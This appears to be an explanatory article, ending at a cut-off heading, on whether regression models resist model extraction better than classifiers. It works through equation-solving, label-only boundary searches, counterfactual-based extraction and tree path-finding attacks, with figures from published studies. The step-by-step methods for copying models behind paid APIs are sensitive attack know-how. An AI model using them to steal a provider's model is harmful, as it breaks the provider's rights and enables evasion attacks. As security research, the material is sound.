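# Do regression models resist model extraction better than classifiers?

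## What model extraction is and how success is measured

In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker sends inputs to a machine-learning model and uses the outputs to build a second model that behaves like the first. The attacker never sees the original model's code or its parameters, the numbers set during training.

A regression model returns a real number, such as the price of a house, while a classifier picks from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam". Research on extraction has mostly focused on classifiers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on stealing model behaviour, 47 of which attacked image classifiers. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) also describes earlier work as concentrated on classification. Regression has been studied far less, so any answer on whether it resists copying better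 has to rely partly on reasoning about how much each kind of output reveals.

### The target, the attacker and the copy

The usual setting for model extraction is a paid prediction service. A company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and lets customers query it through an API, an interface that accepts an input and returns a prediction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the providers, which typically charge by the query. The model behind the API is the target. The attacker ends up with a copy, which papers also call a "surrogate", "substitute" or "knockoff".

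*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied this threat model to commercial services. The attacker can send inputs and read outputs but has no prior knowledge of the parameters or training data, and may or may not know the model type. The goal is to match the model closely with as few queries as possible.

Studies usually give the attacker a query budget, a maximum number of inputs, because each query may cost money and a large number may attract the provider's attention. Money alone was never much of a barrier. In 2016, Google's minimum price was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, or $50 for 100,000. Oliynyk and colleagues warn against confusing the budget with the number of queries an attack needs, because a copy may stop improving well before the budget runs out. Most of the image-classifier experiments in their review used fewer than 50,000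 queries. Attacks that have no real images to start with and must synthesise their inputs usually need millions.

An attacker can copy a model from its answers in two broad ways. The first is to collect inputs, record the target's answer to each, train a new model on the pairs and test it on held-out inputs. This works on almost any model, but the copy is only approximate. The second is to choose inputs whose answers let the attacker calculate the parameters directly, in the simplest case by solving equations. This can produce an exact copy, but it needs a method designed for the type of model.

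*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance, which call for different kinds of copy. A thief wants the product without having to collect data, design the model and train it. Someone doing reconnaissance wants a private replica on which to practise offline before turning to the real service. They can use it to search for inputs that slip past a spam filter, or to try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

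Model extraction is a commercial concern in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, of 30 September 2026, describes an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Both are the companies' own accounts and concern language models, which answer in text. They illustrate the motive for extraction and its scale, but are not evidence about whether regression models resist it better than classifiers.

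### What comes back from a query

A scalar regression model gives one number per query. What a classifier gives depends on how much of its working the service lets out.

A neural-network classifier first computes one real-valued score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns them into class probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. With logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class i is

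pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Jagielski and colleagues set out five levels of access to a classifier's output: the label alone (the class with the highest probability), the label with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. More access should make an attack more effective.

The table gives the most information, in bits, that a single answer can carry at some of these levels, assuming the service prints six decimal places and the regression output lies between 0 and 1. A bit is the information in one answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

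| Answer | Independent real numbers | Most information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label, two classes | none | 1 bit |
| Label, ten classes | none | about 3.3 bits |
| One regression output | 1 | about 20 bits |
| Label with its score, ten classes | 1 | about 23 bits |
| All probabilities, ten classes | 9 | about 160 bits |

Ten probabilities contain only nine independent numbers because they must sum to one. Ten logits can all vary independently, although adding the same constant to each of them doesn't change the probabilities.

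A regression model can be compared with a classifier that returns only a label or with one that returns probabilities, and these comparisons are separate questions. In the second, both models return real numbers. A classifier that exposes its logits looks to an attacker like a regression model with several outputs. The resemblance is closest with two classes, because the service returns p and 1 − p, which amount to one number, and ln(p/(1 − p)) gives the difference between the two logits. Any difference in how hard these two models are to copy must then come from the function itself or the precision of the answer.

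The second question matters in practice because commercial classification services at the time returned more than a label. Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, a smaller prediction service, all returned high-precision confidence values (another name for class probabilities) along with the label.

### Two intuitions that point opposite ways

One argument that regression models leak more is that each answer can carry more information. A number written to six digits can take a million values, so it can carry about 20 bits (log₂ of a million), while a yes/no label carries at most one. Suppose a target has 100 parameters and the attacker wants each of them to six digits. That is about 2,000 bits, so any method needs at least about 2,000 yes/no answers, whereas 100 numbers might be enough. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) states that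 probabilities, logits and regression values all carry more information per query than hard labels. Tramèr and colleagues measured a similar effect on classifiers, where their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model when confidence values were removed.

These are upper limits, and real answers often provide much less information. If an attacker can already predict a label with 99% confidence, receiving it provides about 0.08 bits on average. A label provides the most information when the input lies near the decision boundary, the surface where the target switches from one class to another, but the attacker needs queries to find that surface too. Likewise, a regression model that can return only 16 different values provides at most four bits per answer, however many decimals it prints.

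The opposite intuition, that regression leaks less, has two parts. The first follows from the same counting argument. As the table shows, a ten-class classifier that returns probabilities gives nine independent numbers per query, while a scalar regressor gives one.

Regression models might be harder to copy than label-only classifiers, even though each answer gives the attacker more information, because the copy has to get the value right everywhere. A copy of a label-only classifier only has to put the boundary in the right place, and anything it computes elsewhere will do as long as it gives the correct label.

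Suppose two services use the same model, which predicts a number. One returns the number, and the other returns only whether the number exceeds a published threshold. Every attack on the second service also works on the first, because the attacker can apply the threshold themselves. Seeing the number therefore never makes it harder to reproduce the yes/no decisions. Regression can look harder to extract than label-only classification only if the standard of success is raised from matching decisions to matching values. This argument doesn't extend to classifiers that return probabilities. A ten-class image model and a house-price model, for example, are different functions, and the outputs of one can't be derived from the outputs of the other.

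### Four measures of a good copy

Fidelity is how closely the copy's answers match the target's, whether or not the target is right. Task accuracy is how well the copy predicts the true answers. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) links these measures to the two motives: a thief should prefer accuracy and would welcome a copy that corrects the target's mistakes, while an attacker on reconnaissance wants the mistakes reproduced. High accuracy doesn't guarantee equally high fidelity, since two yes/no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may agree on every input or on as few as 80%.

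For classifiers, fidelity by convention nearly always means label agreement, the share of test inputs on which the copy and the target predict the same class. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defines fidelity through a distance between the two models' outputs. The researcher picks the distance to suit the target and the goal, and label agreement is one of several options. Tramèr and colleagues counted disagreements for labels and, for probabilities, used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities.

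Measured success also depends on the test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues reported one error on data resembling the training set and another on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on a target classifier's answers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, while varying the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 60.2% of uniformly random inputs. Giving the copy the target's own random seeds raised agreement on the test images only to 93.7%, which suggests that training alone falls somewhat short of a perfect match.

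For regression the common measure is R², the share of variance in the reference values that the predictions explain. With reference values y, their mean ȳ and the copy's predictions ŷ,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

R² is 1 when the copy's predictions match the reference values exactly, 0 when the copy always predicts their mean, and negative when it does worse than that. It measures fidelity if the reference values are the target model's predictions and task accuracy if they are the true values, so a reported R² means little without knowing which were used.

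The strictest standard is exact recovery, which means finding parameters that make the copy agree with the target on every input, up to numerical precision. Jagielski and colleagues call this functionally equivalent extraction. The copy's parameters can differ from the target's, because reordering the units inside a network doesn't change its outputs. Testing a finite number of inputs cannot prove equivalence, and Jagielski and colleagues show that checking it for two neural networks is computationally intractable in general, even with both sets of weights.

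Matching the target on every input is also a weaker requirement for a label-only classifier than for a regression model. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when a function f(x) is positive and "no" otherwise. A copy that uses 3f(x) instead gives the same label on every input, so it counts as an exact recovery. If the target were a regression model that returns f(x), a copy that returns 3f(x) would be wrong wherever f(x) is not zero.

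### Why the scores do not compare

To compare R² with the percentage of matching labels, suppose the target's values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a classifier built on the same target outputs "yes" for values above 0.5.

The first copy is always 0.05 too high, so its squared error is 0.0025 on every input. The variance of the target's values is 1/12, or about 0.083, so R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.083 = 0.97. The copy gets the label wrong only where the target's value lies between 0.45 and 0.5, which gives 95% label agreement. It never returns the target's exact value, so its rate of exact matches is zero.

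The second copy returns only 0 or 1, always on the correct side of the threshold, so it has 100% label agreement. Its mean squared error is 1/12, the same as the variance, so its R² is 0. A copy that answered 0.5 to every input would also have an R² of 0.

The first copy is better by R² and the second is better by label agreement, and both results are correct. A paper that reports an R² of 0.97 for a regressor and another that reports 95% label agreement for a classifier may be describing the same copy.

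The scores also depend on how the target's values are spread, even when the copy's error stays the same. If the copy is still 0.05 too high but the target's values all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, R² drops from 0.97 to 0.25 and label agreement from 95% to 75%. If the values instead all lie below 0.4 or above 0.6, leaving a gap around the threshold, label agreement rises to 100% and R² is about 0.98.

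Using R² for both classifiers and regressors, as Samuelson does at a budget of 500 queries, only partly solves the problem. On a confident classifier, R² mostly measures whether the copy gets the side right, much as label agreement does. For example, if a two-class model returns 0.02 for half of its inputs and 0.98 for the other half, the crude copy that answers 0 or 1 on the correct side has an R² of 0.998, compared with 0 against the uniform target.

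Results are also hard to compare across papers because several things usually change at once. Oliynyk and colleagues hold that two attacks are comparable only if they assume the same attacker's knowledge, which includes the training data available, the architecture and the form of the target's answers. For similar reasons, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) decline to rank extraction methods across papers in *SoK*, their review of attacks that exploit model explanations. They ask that tests of what an explanation adds keep everything else fixed.

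The cleanest experiment would keep the target, inputs, budget and training method the same and change only whether the service returns the number or the thresholded label. Even then, only label agreement would allow a fair comparison between the two copies, because labels alone do not determine the scale of the numbers behind them.

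## Linear models queried for numbers, probabilities and labels

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant, the offset:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

A service can use this function to give three kinds of answer. If it returns f(x) itself, the model is a linear regression. If it converts f(x) into a probability and returns that, the model is a logistic regression, which is a classifier despite its name. The service can also return only a label, "yes" when f(x) is positive and "no" otherwise. The weights can be identical in all three cases, so any difference in the attacker's workload comes from the kind of answer returned.

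### Solving for the weights

Each query to a linear regression model gives the attacker one equation in the unknown weights and offset, because the attacker knows both the input x and the output f(x). A model with d input features has d + 1 unknowns, so the attacker needs d + 1 linearly independent equations to find them.

Suppose the target is f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5. An attacker can recover the whole model with three queries. The input (0, 0) returns 5, which is the offset. The input (1, 0) returns 8, so the first weight is 8 − 5 = 3, and (0, 1) returns 3, so the second is 3 − 5 = −2. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) return 5, 6 and 7, but because they lie on a line, the attacker learns only the offset and the sum of the weights. Inputs drawn at random almost never lie on a line.

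No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send them all in one batch. The attacker can use a fourth query to check whether the target is linear. The copy predicts 6 at (1, 1), so if the service returns a different answer, the target is not linear.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, use linear regression as their example of a model that is easy to extract. They also give a formal definition of extraction. The attacker knows which class of functions the target belongs to, such as all linear regressions with d inputs, but not which member of the class it is. The definition fixes an error measure, Err, and a tolerance, ε, in advance. The attacker sends at most q queries and then outputs a copy, f̂. The attack is an ε-extraction of complexity q and confidence γ if

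Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ

for every target in the class.

For linear regression, Err is the sum of the absolute differences between the target's parameters and the copy's. Solving the equations is then a 0-extraction of complexity d + 1 and confidence 1, meaning it always recovers the target's parameters exactly. This assumes exact arithmetic. A real service returns a limited number of digits, which limits how precisely the attacker can recover the weights.

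### Probabilities cost the same

A logistic regression passes f(x) through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x))).

The sigmoid always increases, so each probability p corresponds to exactly one value of f(x), which the attacker can recover by computing ln(p / (1 − p)). This leaves the same problem as linear regression, with d + 1 unknowns.

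For the example model, the same three inputs return probabilities of 0.993307, 0.999665 and 0.952574. Inverting them gives 5.000, 8.001 and 3.000, so the attacker estimates the first weight as 3.001 instead of 3. The difference comes from rounding to six decimals, which causes larger errors where the sigmoid is nearly flat, at probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this attack, which they call equation-solving, on logistic regressions trained on six data sets with between 2 and 112 inputs. They copied each model with d + 1 queries, an average of 41 and a maximum of 113. The copies gave the same labels as the originals on every input tested, and the total variation distance between their probabilities was below 10⁻⁹. The number of queries did not depend on the amount of training data. A model trained on a data set of 48,842 records took 109 queries to copy.

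Their experiment didn't include a linear regression, but a linear regression on the same inputs has the same number of unknowns and gives the same number of equations per query. Extracting a regression that returns its value therefore takes as many queries as extracting a two-class logistic model that returns its probability.

Hidden preprocessing can affect the number of queries more than the choice between these two outputs does. The synthetic data set Circles has only two inputs, so the attack on a local model took three queries. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a model on the same data through Amazon's service, the default settings sorted each numeric input into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The attacker then had to find the edges of the bins before solving any equations, which raised the total to 278 queries. The same preprocessing would add the same work to an attack on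 a linear regression.

### What labels leave out

A label gives the attacker an inequality, f(x) > 0 or f(x) ≤ 0, whereas a number gives an equation. To get an equation from labels, the attacker has to find an input on the decision boundary, where f(x) = 0.

Binary search can find points on the boundary. In the example, (0, 0) gets a "yes" and (−10, 0) gets a "no", so the boundary crosses the x₁ axis somewhere between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Narrowing the range from 10 to 0.001, a factor of 10,000, takes 14 halvings. The search ends near x₁ = −1.667. A second search, between (0, 0) and (0, 10), ends near x₂ = 2.5.

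These two boundary points give the equations −1.667w₁ + b = 0 and 2.5w₂ + b = 0, so w₁ = 0.6b and w₂ = −0.4b. The labels determine only the sign of b, which is positive because the label at (0, 0) is "yes". Setting b to 1 gives the copy 0.6x₁ − 0.4x₂ + 1, which is the target divided by 5. Apart from small errors left by the search, the copy's labels match the target's everywhere. The attacker used 31 queries, including the three that established the starting labels, while three were enough for either real-valued service.

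As in the earlier 3f(x) example, the copy lacks the target's scale, so its labels are right but its values and probabilities are wrong. At (0, 0), the target's value is 5 and its probability is 0.993, while the copy gives 1 and 0.731. A single real-valued answer from the target, at any input off the boundary, would correct the scale, but more labels wouldn't.

In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published a general attack on linear classifiers that uses line searches of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their logistic regressions with the probabilities withheld. The attack needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, 50 times as many as equation-solving.

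Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that the number of queries the Lowd–Meek attack needs also depends on the weights themselves. Changing an input with a very small weight barely changes f(x), so the search has to cover a large range before the label changes. If the second weight in the example were −0.002, the boundary would cross the x₂ axis at 2,500, far outside the range searched above. Equation-solving avoids this problem in exact arithmetic, because a small weight requires one equation, like any other weight.

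An attacker who can tolerate a copy that gets some labels wrong can use fewer queries. In adaptive retraining, another attack that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the attacker trains a copy on the labels of some random inputs, queries new inputs close to the copy's boundary, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the target on over 99% of tested inputs. Adaptive retraining did better than Lowd–Meek when queries were few, but worse when there were enough to search along every feature. It also worked about as well when the service itself converted categories into numbers, a setup that defeats Lowd–Meek because the attacker can't vary a categorical feature smoothly.

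### Choosing inputs well

Random inputs are good enough for equation-solving, but when the model returns only labels, most random queries are wasted. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the labels already collected often determine the labels of other inputs. In the example, (0, 0) is a "yes" and (−4, 0) is a "no". A flat boundary can cross a straight line only once, so (−8, 0) must also be a "no", and the attacker would learn nothing by querying it. As the copy improves, more random inputs have labels that are already determined in this way.

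In one dimension, locating a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random inputs but only ten steps of binary search. Active learning is the study of which examples a learner should ask to have labelled. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that extraction is active learning in which the learner may invent its own inputs, so any algorithm for that kind of active learning is also an extraction attack.

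They tried one such algorithm on a linear classifier for handwritten digits with 64 inputs. It needed 900 label queries, which would cost 9 cents at Amazon's price, to reduce the error to 0.0001. They measured error as the distance between the weight vectors of the original model and the copy, after scaling both to length 1. The Lowd–Meek attack used 1,879 queries on the same data and ended at a distance of 0.665, an angle of nearly 40 degrees between the two boundaries. The comparison is a little unfair to Lowd–Meek, which wasn't designed to minimise this distance.

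A direction in 64 dimensions has 63 free coordinates. Fixing each to one part in 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so by the counting argument from the previous section, the whole direction takes roughly 840 yes/no answers. An attack that uses 900 therefore has little room for improvement. A linear regression with 64 inputs takes 65 queries, so at this precision even a perfect label-only attack would need about 13 times as many queries as an attack on the regression. This factor grows with the precision the attacker wants.

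### More than two classes

Multiclass logistic regression gives each class its own weights and offset and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function. A model with c classes and d inputs therefore has c(d + 1) parameters, but each query returns c probabilities and so gives c equations, of which c − 1 are independent.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a five-class model with 105 inputs and 530 parameters. With 265 queries, half the number of parameters, the copy matched the target's label on 99.96% of test inputs and 99.75% of uniformly random ones. With 530 queries, it matched on all of them. Across all their multiclass data sets, one query per parameter, or 260 on average, was enough for a perfect match on the tested inputs. When they had only labels, getting past 99.9% agreement took 100 queries per parameter, or 26,000 on average. They made these label-only copies by retraining,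 because the Lowd–Meek attack doesn't apply to more than two classes.

They treated the probability equations as non-linear and solved them by numerical optimisation. For a softmax model, taking logarithms makes the equations linear. For any two classes i and j,

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ),

where wᵢ is now the whole list of weights for class i, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The right-hand side is just a linear regression. Comparing every other class with one reference class gives c − 1 of these regressions, and a single query provides an equation for each. If the probabilities are precise enough, d + 1 queries recover all the differences between classes, which are all that the output depends on. For the five-class model that is 106 queries, the same as for a scalar regression with 105 inputs.

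So a regression model's numeric output reveals more than a classifier's output only when the classifier returns just the label, without probabilities. The five-class model gives four independent equations per query and the scalar regression gives one, but the five-class model takes no fewer queries to copy because it has four times as many unknowns that affect its output.

The same arithmetic applies to regressions with several outputs. If a company offered five separate linear regressions with 105 inputs each, copying them all would take 530 queries. If each query returned all five values together, 106 queries would be enough. The number of queries needed depends on how many unknowns there are and how many numbers each query returns, not on whether the model is called a regression or a classifier.

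### When an explanation comes with the label

Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, the smallest change to an input that would have flipped its label, such as the extra income that would have got a refused loan approved. Otto and colleagues prove that one such explanation can reveal the entire decision boundary of a linear classifier, including a logistic regression that returns only labels.

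If the service measures the size of a change by ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. The direction of the change therefore gives the relative sizes of the weights, and the point where it ends fixes the offset. In the running example, the counterfactual for (0, 0) is (−1.154, 0.769). The boundary passes through that point at right angles to the change, so its equation is

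−1.154x₁ + 0.769x₂ = 1.923.

Multiplying by −2.6 gives 3x₁ − 2x₂ = −5, which is the target's boundary. One ordinary label then shows which side is "yes".

This works for any number of inputs, and for any distance whose formula is differentiable away from zero. The largest logistic regression that Tramèr and colleagues copied had 112 inputs and took 113 queries with probabilities or 5,650 with labels. One exact counterfactual and one label would have been enough to copy its decisions, but not to recover the scale of its weights. This is consistent with the counting argument, because a counterfactual for 112 inputs is a list of 112 real numbers. A service that hides its probabilities but returns counterfactuals of this kind reveals far more information than it withholds.

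The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how the service measures distance. Suppose it instead adds up the absolute changes to each input, a measure that isn't differentiable everywhere. The nearest counterfactual may then change only the input with the largest weight. From (0, 0) in the example it is (−1.667, 0), which gives one point on the boundary and shows that the second weight is no larger in size than the first. Otto and colleagues show that d + 1 counterfactuals are generally enough under distances like this, the same number of queries as for a linear regression.

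A service can also return robust counterfactuals, which stay on the other side of the boundary even if the input shifts slightly. If the attacker knows how large a shift these counterfactuals tolerate, one of them and one label are enough to extract the model under a differentiable distance. Under the other distances, the bound is d + 1 robust counterfactuals and d + 1 labels.

All of these results are proofs that assume the service always finds the true nearest counterfactual and every input can take any real value. Practical systems often return an approximate counterfactual, and many have categorical inputs or inputs that the applicant can't change. Otto and colleagues leave those cases open.

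A regression service that returns explanations with its predictions can be just as exposed. If a linear regression reported how much each input added to its prediction, an attacker could divide each contribution by the input's value and recover every weight from a single query, provided no input was zero.

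## Regression trees and classification trees under the same attack

Equation-solving works on linear models because every answer depends on all the weights. A decision tree has no such equation, because it sorts inputs into groups and gives every input in a group the same answer. Most small changes to an input therefore don't change the answer. An attacker can still copy the tree by working out which group an input fell into, and a regression tree's number usually identifies the group better than a classification tree's label does.

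A tree tests one feature of an input at a time, for example whether a house's floor area is at most 100 m². Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The prediction is a class in a classification tree and a number in a regression tree, typically the average target value of the training records that reached the leaf.

Consider a small regression tree that predicts house prices from the floor area (0 to 200 m²) and the distance to the city centre (0 to 30 km). It has three leaves:

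- area up to 100 m²: $180,000
- area above 100 m², distance up to 10 km: $320,000
- area above 100 m², distance above 10 km: $195,000

### Finding the paths

Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for trees called path-finding. It treats the model's answer as an identifier for the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time, and a change in the identifier shows that the input has crossed into another leaf.

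Suppose the attacker starts with a 60 m² house 20 km from the centre, and the service returns $180,000. Changing the area to 0 gives the same price, but changing it to 200 gives $195,000, so there is a threshold between 60 and 200. Eight steps of binary search locate it to within 1 m². Changing the distance to 0 or to 30 doesn't change the price. Since a leaf covers an unbroken range of each feature, the attacker can conclude that distance doesn't matter for a house of this size.

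The attacker now knows the conditions for the first leaf and has an input that reaches another, the 200 m² house at 20 km. Repeating the procedure from there reveals the 10 km threshold and the $320,000 leaf. A search from that leaf finds nothing new, so the attack ends with a complete copy. For a categorical feature, such as the type of roof, the attacker tries every category.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that this method finds every leaf if all the identifiers are different and no threshold lies closer to the next than the precision of the search. The method is wasteful, though. In the example it finds the 100 m² threshold three times, once from each leaf. With l leaves and d numeric features, it runs l × d searches, each of which may meet up to l thresholds. If a feature's range has width b and the attacker wants thresholds to a precision of ε, each threshold takes up to log₂(b/ε) queries.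 The total is therefore at most on the order of

l² · d · log₂(b/ε).

### When two leaves give the same answer

Now suppose the service uses the same tree but returns only whether the price is above $200,000. The attacker starts from the same house and gets a "no". Setting the area to 0 or 200 gives "no" again, and so does setting the distance to 0 or 30. After these five queries, the attack has found no thresholds and stops with a copy that always answers "no".

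That copy is wrong for every large house near the centre, which is one-sixth of all possible inputs. The tree splits on area, but the attacker crossed from the $180,000 leaf into the $195,000 leaf, and both give a "no". The attack never reached the part of the tree where distance matters.

The outcome depends on the starting point. If the attack starts from a 200 m² house at the centre, the first answer is "yes", the attack finds both thresholds, and the copy labels every house correctly. The copy doesn't need to separate the $180,000 leaf from the $195,000 leaf, because both have the same label. Two leaves with the same answer therefore hinder the attack only when they keep it from finding a leaf with a different answer.

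Leaves in a regression tree rarely share a value. If 155 leaves had values scattered at random over a million possible numbers, the chance that any two matched would be about 1.2%. A classification tree with two classes must repeat a label if it has more than two leaves. Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *BarkBeetle*, give this difference as the reason path-finding does better on regression trees. The advantage would shrink for a regression tree with few possible values, such as one trained on star ratings with a single record in each leaf.

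If a classification service also returns a confidence value, the attacker can identify a leaf by its label and confidence value together, so two leaves look the same only if they match on both. In a tree, the confidence value depends on how many of the training records at the leaf belong to the predicted class.

In theory, unique identifiers can also greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. For trees whose features are all yes/no, path-finding needs a number of queries proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. Tramèr and colleagues compare this with an older algorithm by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour that uses only labels. Its query count can grow with 2 to the power of the tree's depth. A lopsided tree with 30 leaves can be 29 levels deep, and 2²⁹ is over 500 million. The older algorithm also extends to regression trees, but its query count then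 grows with the size of the output range. Path-finding avoids this growth because it only checks whether two numbers are equal.

### Eight trees from BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested path-finding on eight trees that BigML users had made public. Two were regression trees. Medical Cover predicts medical charges from the demographics of US states, and Bitcoin Price predicts the market price from daily opening and closing values. The researchers ran the trees locally and kept only the information that BigML's service would have returned. The identifier was the prediction plus its confidence, which BigML supplies for both kinds of tree.

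The table gives the share of inputs on which the copy matched the target, first for test data and then for uniformly random inputs. An incomplete query leaves some features blank.

| Tree | Answer | Leaves | Different identifiers | Match, complete queries | Queries | Match, incomplete queries | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Cover | number | 49 | 49 | 100% / 100% | 5,966 | 100% / 100% | 1,788 |
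| Bitcoin Price | number | 155 | 155 | 100% / 100% | 31,956 | 100% / 100% | 7,390 |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 51 classes | 318 | 318 | 100% / 100% | 101,057 | 100% / 100% | 29,609 |
| German Credit | 2 classes | 26 | 25 | 100% / 100% | 1,722 | 100% / 100% | 1,150 |
| GSS Survey | 3 classes | 159 | 113 | 99.98% / 99.61% | 7,434 | 100% / 99.65% | 2,752 |
| Email Importance | 2 classes | 109 | 55 | 99.13% / 99.90% | 12,888 | 99.81% / 99.99% | 4,081 |
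| Steak Survey | 5 classes | 193 | 28 | 92.45% / 86.40% | 3,652 | 100% / 100% | 4,013 |
| Email Spam | 2 classes | 219 | 78 | 87.20% / 100% | 42,324 | 99.70% / 100% | 21,808 |

With complete queries, the attack recovered both regression trees perfectly but only two of the six classification trees. One of those two, the IRS tree, was the largest of the eight, and its 318 leaves all had different identifiers. The other, German Credit, had one duplicate identifier. Unique identifiers therefore explain the results better than the type of tree does, and regression trees are easier targets mainly because their leaves nearly always have unique identifiers. In both regression trees, every leaf predicted a different number, so the attack would have worked without the confidence values.

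The amount of training data helps explain the duplicates. The Steak Survey tree, which predicts how people like their steak cooked, has 193 leaves for 430 records, or about two per leaf. So few records allow only a handful of confidence values. More data doesn't always prevent duplicates. Email Spam has about 21 records per leaf, yet its 219 leaves share 78 identifiers. Bitcoin Price has only about seven records per leaf but no duplicates, because averages of real-valued prices are rarely equal.

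The Email Spam results also depend heavily on the choice of test inputs. The copy was wrong on almost 13% of the test emails but matched the target on all the uniformly random inputs. The leaves it missed evidently cover very little of the input space but receive a substantial share of real emails.

The attack used 122 queries per leaf on the Medical Cover regression tree and 206 on the Bitcoin Price one, which falls between the 66 for the German Credit classification tree and the 318 for the IRS one. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, rates this path-finding attack as the least efficient of those it discusses. A linear regression with the seven features of the Bitcoin data would take eight queries, while the tree took almost 32,000. For these models, the number of queries depended far more on whether the model was a tree or a linear function than on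 whether it predicted a number or a class.

### Leaving features blank

At the time, BigML also accepted queries with missing features. When the tree reached a test on a feature the user had left blank, it stopped and returned the prediction stored at that point. An attacker could use this to work out the tree's structure from the top down. An empty query returned the prediction at the first test. The attacker then filled in one feature at a time, and only the feature used in that test moved the input further down. The attacker could repeat this at each level below.

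The attacker no longer has to search every feature from every leaf, so the number of queries fell by a factor of 3.3 for Medical Cover and 4.3 for Bitcoin Price. For five of the classification trees, it fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3.4. The Steak Survey tree took slightly more queries than before because the first version of the attack had missed most of the tree and stopped early.

Incomplete queries improved the copies' accuracy only for classification trees, since the copies of regression trees were already at 100%. The Steak Survey copy rose from 92.45% to 100% even though the tree's leaves still had only 28 identifiers, a result that surprised Tramèr and colleagues. A likely reason is that BigML also listed the features the tree had used to reach each prediction, so the attacker could see that a test existed even when the predictions on either side were the same.

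They also ran both versions of the attack against BigML's live service, on a German Credit tree they had set up as a paid model from another account. Both copies were exact. The attack took 17 minutes with complete queries and under 11 minutes with incomplete ones, mostly because the service took about half a second to answer each query.

None of these experiments tests the attack on classification trees when the service returns only labels. Tramèr and colleagues expected training a new tree on the labels to work badly, because the standard training methods choose each split greedily, without looking ahead to later ones.

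### A stricter test in 2026

In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) filled this gap by running path-finding on ten new trees. Regression trees returned only a number and classification trees only a label, without confidence values, and the attack used no incomplete queries. They trained all the trees on BigML with the default settings and used Tramèr and colleagues' published code.

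They began with a coarse search precision of 100 and halved it after each run. They stopped when the copy was perfect, a run took longer than an hour, or ten runs in a row gave the same score. The table shows the best run for each tree. The score is the share of training inputs on which the copy gave exactly the same answer as the target.

| Tree | Answer | Features used | Leaves | Queries | Exact matches |
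|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | number | 25 | 158 | 28,088 | 1.00 |
| CT Slices | number | 144 | 235 | 145 | 0.03 |
| Iris | 3 classes | 3 | 9 | 24 | 0.95 |
| Parkinsons | 2 classes | 10 | 17 | 407 | 0.89 |
| Musk V2 | 2 classes | 70 | 116 | 9,386 | 0.84 |
| Spam | 2 classes | 45 | 207 | 3,305 | 0.82 |
| Breast Cancer | 2 classes | 13 | 20 | 597 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF Heart | 2 classes | 21 | 26 | 438 | 0.73 |
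| EEG Eye | 2 classes | 14 | 227 | 3,612 | 0.64 |
| Diabetes | 2 classes | 8 | 126 | 193 | 0.54 |

Path-finding recovered one regression tree completely and failed almost completely on the other. It recovered none of the eight classification trees, including the Iris tree, which has only nine leaves. Many of these attempts ended early, as in the house-price example. On the Diabetes tree, 193 queries can explore only a small fraction of the 126 leaves. Adding confidence values to the labels improved the results considerably, which fits the pattern from 2016.

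Chandrasekaran and colleagues had earlier proposed an attack on trees that doesn't need leaf identifiers. According to Sander and colleagues, it takes even more queries than path-finding and is only slightly more accurate. Their own attack, which also observes the processor while it runs the model, copied all ten trees perfectly.

### Why one regression tree failed

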